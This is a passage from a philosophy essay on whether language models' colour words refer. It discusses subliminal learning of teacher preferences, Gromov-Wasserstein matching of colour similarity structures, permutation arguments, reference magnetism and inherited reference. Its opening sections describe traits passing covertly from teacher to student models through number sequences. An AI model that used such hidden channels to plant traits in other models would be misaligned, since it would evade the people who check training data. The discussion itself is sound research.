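If a teacher model instructed to love cats writes one file of numbers, and the same model without that instruction writes another, a person will see only arbitrary numbers in both. A statistician could find that some numbers are slightly more common in one file, but nothing about those numbers would suggest cats. A model with the right weights, however, links only the first file to cats. This grouping is model-specific in the strict sense, since even another language model may not share it. It is also projectible in Goodman's sense, since the model extends it from numbers to questions about animals.

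Concepts transferred through hidden signals can still follow familiar groupings. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that each favoured one of 30 colours, then measured how much more likely the students became to name each colour as their favourite. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". When the teacher favoured vermilion, "red" and "scarlet" gained most, and "vermilion" hardly gained. Across five models and several kinds of output, including code and the symbols of chemical elements, the gains were concentrated among colours, animals or cities in the same group as the teacher's favourite.

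Zhao and Zhong also found that teachers with similar favourites tended to change the numbers in similar ways. This doesn't fit well with Hadley and Gultepe's suggestion that similar instructions need not produce similar data. Both could be partly right if the connection between colours and numbers is accidental but similar colours have similar internal vectors. Emerald and green would then leave similar traces in the numbers for the same reason that the model treats them as similar colours. The human-like arrangement would already be in the shared base model, and the numbers would only activate it.

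Subliminal learning shows that a model responds to hidden statistics in its training text, but not that its ordinary concepts have changed. A student that names cats more often may still consider a cat more like a lion than like a trout. Amjith and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this. They gave students photographs unrelated to the teacher's favourite and found that the internal representations had shifted slightly towards it. Much of the shift came from a single vector that the student added to everything. Adding the same vector v to two representations x and y leaves the difference between them unchanged:

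(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y

To the extent that the change is constant in this way, the student's preferences can shift without changing the distances between its concepts. The researchers did not measure those distances directly.

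## Whether shared similarity structure fixes what a model's words refer to

Even if a model agreed perfectly with people about which colours are alike, its word "green" might not refer to green. Putnam argued that the way a word is used doesn't by itself settle what it refers to. Statements about similarity are also uses of words, so his argument applies to them too, whether a person or a machine makes them.

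### Three objects and two interpretations

Suppose a language has names for only three objects, "Leaf", "Tomato" and "Lemon". Its speakers say that Leaf is green, that Tomato is red, and that Tomato is more like Lemon than like Leaf. We can interpret these sentences in the ordinary way, or we can rotate the referents so that "Leaf" refers to the tomato, "Tomato" to the lemon, and "Lemon" to the leaf.

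| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Rotated interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaf" | the leaf | the tomato |
| "Tomato" | the tomato | the lemon |
| "Lemon" | the lemon | the leaf |
| "green" | applies to the leaf | applies to the tomato |
| "red" | applies to the tomato | applies to the lemon |
| "is more like … than …" | tomato, lemon, leaf | lemon, leaf, tomato |

"Leaf is green" is true on both interpretations, because in the rotated one "Leaf" refers to the tomato and "green" applies to it. "Lemon is green" is false on both. The similarity judgment also stays true, since the rotation reinterprets "is more like" along with the other words.

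If the leaf turned brown, the two interpretations in the table would no longer make the same sentences true. We can prevent this by letting "green" apply to any object that comes just after a green one in the rotation. "Leaf is green" then means that the tomato comes just after something green, which is true exactly when the leaf is green. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes the general result that a reassignment of this kind preserves the truth conditions of every sentence, meaning the circumstances in which it would be true. On one such interpretation, "that puffin" refers to a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri.

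One might reply that "green" refers to green things because they cause people to use the word. Putnam objected that this only adds another sentence to the language, and that we can reassign what "cause" refers to as well. Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that this objection confuses a constraint on reference with a sentence describing it. The constraint can work simply because it holds, whether or not anyone accepts the sentence. Putnam's argument therefore shows that something other than accepted sentences must help to fix reference, but it leaves open what that is.

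Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, applies a related argument to language models. Nissani imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts, but whose words look the same and follow one another with the same probabilities. A model that had learned only these probabilities could not determine which community's concepts its words stood for. Nissani concludes that language models can't understand what they write.

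Nissani assumes, but does not show, that two such communities are possible, although the order of words in a language depends heavily on what its speakers talk about. The argument also concerns only what a model could infer. The model's training text came from only one of the two communities, and this may determine what the words refer to even if the model cannot infer it.

### Matching colours without labels

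When researchers correlate two similarity matrices, they assume that the model's "red" corresponds to people's red. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They used ratings of how different 93 colours looked, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from hex codes. The team then used a program to try to match the colours in one matrix to those in another, using only the distances.

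It looked for the match with the lowest cost, where

cost = Σ (D(ij) − D′(kl))² · Γ(ik) · Γ(jl)

D and D′ are the two sets of distances, and Γ(ik) is how strongly the program matches item i in the first set to item k in the second. For a one-to-one match, the objective function is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between corresponding distances.

Suppose people place red and orange 1 unit apart, red and blue 3 apart, and orange and blue 4 apart. A model has three unlabelled colours, with x and z 1 unit apart, x and y 3 apart, and y and z 4 apart. There are six ways to match the model's colours to the human ones. The last column shows how badly each match would fit if blue were 4 units from both red and orange, and y were 4 units from both x and z.

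| x, y, z matched to | Cost, three different distances | Cost, two equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue, orange | 0 | 0 |
| orange, blue, red | 2 | 0 |
| red, orange, blue | 8 | 18 |
| orange, red, blue | 14 | 18 |
| blue, orange, red | 14 | 18 |
| blue, red, orange | 18 | 18 |

When all three distances differ, only one match is perfect. When two are equal, swapping red and orange gives a second perfect match, and if all three were equal, all six matches would be perfect. A circle of 12 evenly spaced hues would have 24 perfect matches, because turning it or flipping it over changes no distance. Human colour space is less regular than that circle. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue.

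With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matches, far too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the best-fitting match. They used the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the program had matched correctly. A random match would get about one right on average.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
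|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |
| people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 (7.5%) |

In the last two columns, CIELAB correlates with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, but the program could match almost none of its colours. The comparison with red, green and blue values is a control that the earlier hex-code study lacked. GPT-4 had evidently done more than compare the numbers in the codes, though it may have learned the rest from images as well as text.

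The matching rates probably make some of the differences look larger than they are. In the three-colour example, the second-best match has a total mismatch of only 2, so a small distortion in the distances could make it the best match and swap red and orange. In a nearly symmetric structure, a small distortion can mismatch many colours at once. GPT-3.5's wrong matches were mostly to similar colours, so its structure was closer to the human one than its matching rate of 11 out of 93 suggests.

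Even a perfect and unique match would link the two structures only to each other. If we changed what people's colour words and the model's refer to in the same way, every distance would stay the same and the program would find the same match. The match is like a dictionary between two languages, which someone can use to learn what the words of one language refer to only if they already know what the words of the other refer to.

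A low matching rate is also not evidence that a model's colour words refer to something else. The program matched only seven colours between the two groups of people, but colour-blind speakers still refer to green when they say "green".

### Naturalness and the standards of the interpreter

Williams explains how Lewis's preference for natural meanings excludes rotated interpretations. We score an interpretation by defining each of its meanings in terms of fundamental physics and adding up the lengths of the definitions. However long the definition of "green" is, the definition of "comes just after something green in the rotation" is slightly longer, so the ordinary interpretation has the lower, and so better, score. A speaker's own sense of similarity matters only if it affects how they use words.

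The history of "mass" in physics makes it more plausible that words tend to refer to the more natural of the quantities that fit their use. Newton's use of the word fitted both rest mass and relativistic mass, which includes kinetic energy. Physicists now usually mean rest mass, the more natural quantity, and take Newton to have been talking about it too.

Williams has no idea, however, how anyone would define shoes or string in terms of microphysics. Colour raises another difficulty, because a band of wavelengths is much easier to define than green. If simplicity counted for enough in determining what words refer to, "green" would refer to the band, and people would be wrong about many of the surfaces they call green.

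To avoid such definitions, Williams considers measuring the length of definitions in an ordinary language such as English. Green then needs no definition, because English already has a word for it. Williams calls this *parochial eligibility*, since the interpreter's own categories replace objective naturalness. On this proposal, how natural a category is to humans would directly help fix what words refer to.

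The simplest form of the proposal relies too much on the interpreter's own vocabulary. Suppose French speakers applied "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". "Vert" should then refer to that bluer range, but English has no single word for it, so the theory would wrongly interpret "vert" as closer to green than it is. The theory would also fail for creatures in an alien environment full of things English has no words for.

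Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests repairs to the theory, including adding words for all the categories similar to the English ones, so that English boundaries have no special advantage, and removing words such as "refers", because keeping them would make the theory circular. Starting from English rather than Swahili would still be somewhat arbitrary, but Williams thinks this may be acceptable, drawing on an idea from the philosopher Hartry Field. If only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter for explaining behaviour, ordinary reference and its rotated counterpart are equally adequate. Choosing between them is then partly a convention, like driving on the right, although the rotated version is needlessly complicated.

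If Field is right, the permutation argument gives a user little reason to worry about a language model. On either interpretation, someone who reads "Leaf is green" learns the same thing about when the sentence is true. An interpretation that changes the truth conditions would be more worrying, such as one that extends "turquoise" to colours that people call green.

Chalmers criticises versions of reference magnetism that let naturalness overrule speakers' considered judgments. In an extreme example he attributes to John Hawthorne, "Europe" would refer to a rectangle because a rectangle is simpler than the region on our maps, and almost everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. "Gold" does refer to a chemical element rather than a mixed category that includes fool's gold, but people who know the facts judge this themselves. Naturalness also seems to matter more for "mass" than for "weight",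 and more for "weight" than for "Canberra". Chalmers concludes that naturalness affects reference mostly through speakers' beliefs about what they are discussing.

Beliefs alone can't rule out the rotation, so something else must. Chalmers suggests that a few basic concepts, including some colour concepts, get their reference from direct acquaintance, probably through conscious experience. The reference of other concepts depends on their role in reasoning, with some help from naturalness or from norms about how one ought to reason. Chalmers presents this as a sketch.

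### Meaning from relations between concepts

Similarity structure matters most directly if meaning consists of relations between concepts. Piantadosi and Hill defend this view, called conceptual role theory, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They respond to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns to imitate them, but has never seen the things they discuss. If it had to find a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

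Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference can't be all there is to meaning. We understand "perpetual motion machine", although none can exist. We would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On their view, the octopus lacks one part of the meaning of "coconut" but has others. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters more for some concepts than others.

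Such relations can also make an odd category natural. If Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm, "prime numbers or apples" is a sensible category of topics to discuss with her, though without that background it looks as arbitrary as "tigers or teaspoons". A model that represents only how similar apples and primes are could not capture this, so conceptual role includes much more than a similarity matrix.

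Piantadosi and Hill also think that having the right relations lets a speaker determine what a word refers to. The permutation argument counts against this if the relations are only between concepts, because a rotation preserves all of them. In people, however, some of the relations involve perception and action. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory required links to sensory input and behaviour, which a language model does not have in any straightforward sense. They also mention the problem of holism, which is that if every relation contributes to a word's meaning, a change anywhere in the network could change every meaning.

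### Reference inherited from human text

Perhaps a word refers to something because of how it has been used in the past. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. Luke, a student who has read only that one sentence about Peano, texts the same words. His message is false, since Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano actually describes Gödel, so that belief can't connect the name to Peano. The name refers to Peano through a history of use that leads back to him.

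Putnam's examples show that this history can matter more than similarity. In one, the lakes on a planet called Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have made identical judgments about what was like water. But their words would have referred to different liquids, because each community had always used its word for the liquid around it. In another example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches is still wrong to call an elm a "beech", because ordinary speakers defer to people who know the difference.

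Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have a history of use as well as a form. Because of that history, "Peano" in the text already refers to Peano. If the model belongs to the community that uses the word, its own use also refers to Peano, even though it has no experience of him. They take models' ability to converse in ordinary ways as evidence that models belong to that community, but they don't claim to have proved it.

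The main objection is that models may lack an intention needed for reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, a founder of this approach, required a speaker to *intend* to use a name as others do. Luke presumably intends this, but *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that models do. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on, as when children repeat names.

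Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a system with no intentions could inherit meaning. If a page that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A program that picks words at random from a library also copies meaningful words, but any sentence they form is an accident. A language model, by contrast, reliably produces intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible. Its new sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of the words and the way they fit together.

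New names are a problem for this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him. The problem is more serious if a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, since those parts did not exist before.

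Human intentions could enter in other ways, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each. They could enter through human feedback in training, but models trained without it also write apparently meaningful text. A user might intend the new name to refer to the person the text describes, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt. If the reader's understanding were enough, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet days would be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the problem would be solved by *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A model might then have the intentions needed to introduce a name.

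Similarity structure matters more for new words. Inheritance from human use can explain why a model's "green" refers to green even if the model's similarity judgments are poor. It can't explain what "tovo" refers to, because "tovo" was an invented word and no earlier human use determined which colours it covered when Gemini extended it to further ones. The six examples in the prompt fitted many categories, so the word's boundary depended largely on how Gemini generalized from them.

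Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models benefit from meanings people have already established, but deny that models therefore have those meanings themselves. They argue that human writers connect words to the world by perceiving, acting and taking responsibility for what they claim. A model learns patterns in the resulting text, and a human reader interprets its output. They apply the same argument to conceptual role, since human concepts have their roles partly because of experience. They also apply it to models trained on images, since photographs are made by people too.

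### A model without senses and a model that has changed

Two cases show where the theories disagree. In the first, a model judges colours as people do but has never seen any. In the second, a model used to judge colours as people do but lost that pattern in later training, though it still uses the same words. Lewis, Williams and Chalmers were writing about speakers in general, so the table applies their theories to cases they did not discuss.

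| View | Human similarity judgments, no senses | Same words, human judgments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's magnetism | "green" refers to green if the use fits | no change unless use changes |
| parochial eligibility | the same, by the interpreter's categories | no change, perhaps even if use shifts slightly |
| Chalmers's sketch | doubtful for basic colour concepts | depends on the model's considered judgments |
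| conceptual role | much of the meaning is present | part of the meaning has changed |
| inherited reference | "green" refers to green | no change while the model belongs to the community |

For the first model, the dispute is over whether reference requires experience. It is hard to deny that people born blind refer to green when they ask whether a shirt is green. If they do, a speaker can refer to a colour without having seen it. But blind people can also intend to use the word as others do, and they accept correction from people who can see. The comparison supports the claim that a model doesn't need to see colours to refer to them, but it doesn't settle whether the model needs intentions.

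Suppose the second model now rates violet as closer to aqua than to orange, but still applies the word "violet" to the same things. On most of these views, its colour words refer to the same colours as before, just as a colour-blind person's words refer to the same colours as everyone else's. Piantadosi and Hill would probably count the change as a difference in meaning, though one of degree, because they hold that a colour's relations to other colours are part of the concept. The model's similarity judgments could therefore differ greatly from people's without making its descriptions of colours false.

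It is harder to tell what a word refers to when its use has changed. The speaker network that used "tree" for the ground might have been making false statements about trees, or its word might have come to refer to the ground. A theory of inherited reference would favour the first answer if the network still belonged to the human community, but the network and the listener trained with it could also count as a small community of their own. Parochial eligibility would favour a reading that matched a human category, but it doesn't settle this case because trees and the ground are both human categories. If a model's "green" had moved slightly towards blue, the simple version of parochial eligibility would be more misleading, because it would take the word to mean the human colour and count correct uses as mistakes.

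*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) suggests that the same theory of reference need not apply to every language. History and experts help fix what human words refer to, partly because people defer to them. In a community that ignored them, reference could work differently. Whether a changed model still means what people mean by "green" may therefore depend on how it responds to correction.

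Researchers could test this by finding a word that a model began using in a new way during reinforcement learning, then telling the model how people use it. If the model then treated its earlier statements as mistakes, that would be some evidence that it still deferred to human usage. If it consistently explained that it had meant something else, that would strengthen the case for a new meaning. But post-training often rewards assistants for accepting corrections, so an apology alone would be weak evidence. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the model went back to its new use in later reasoning, when nobody had asked about the word.
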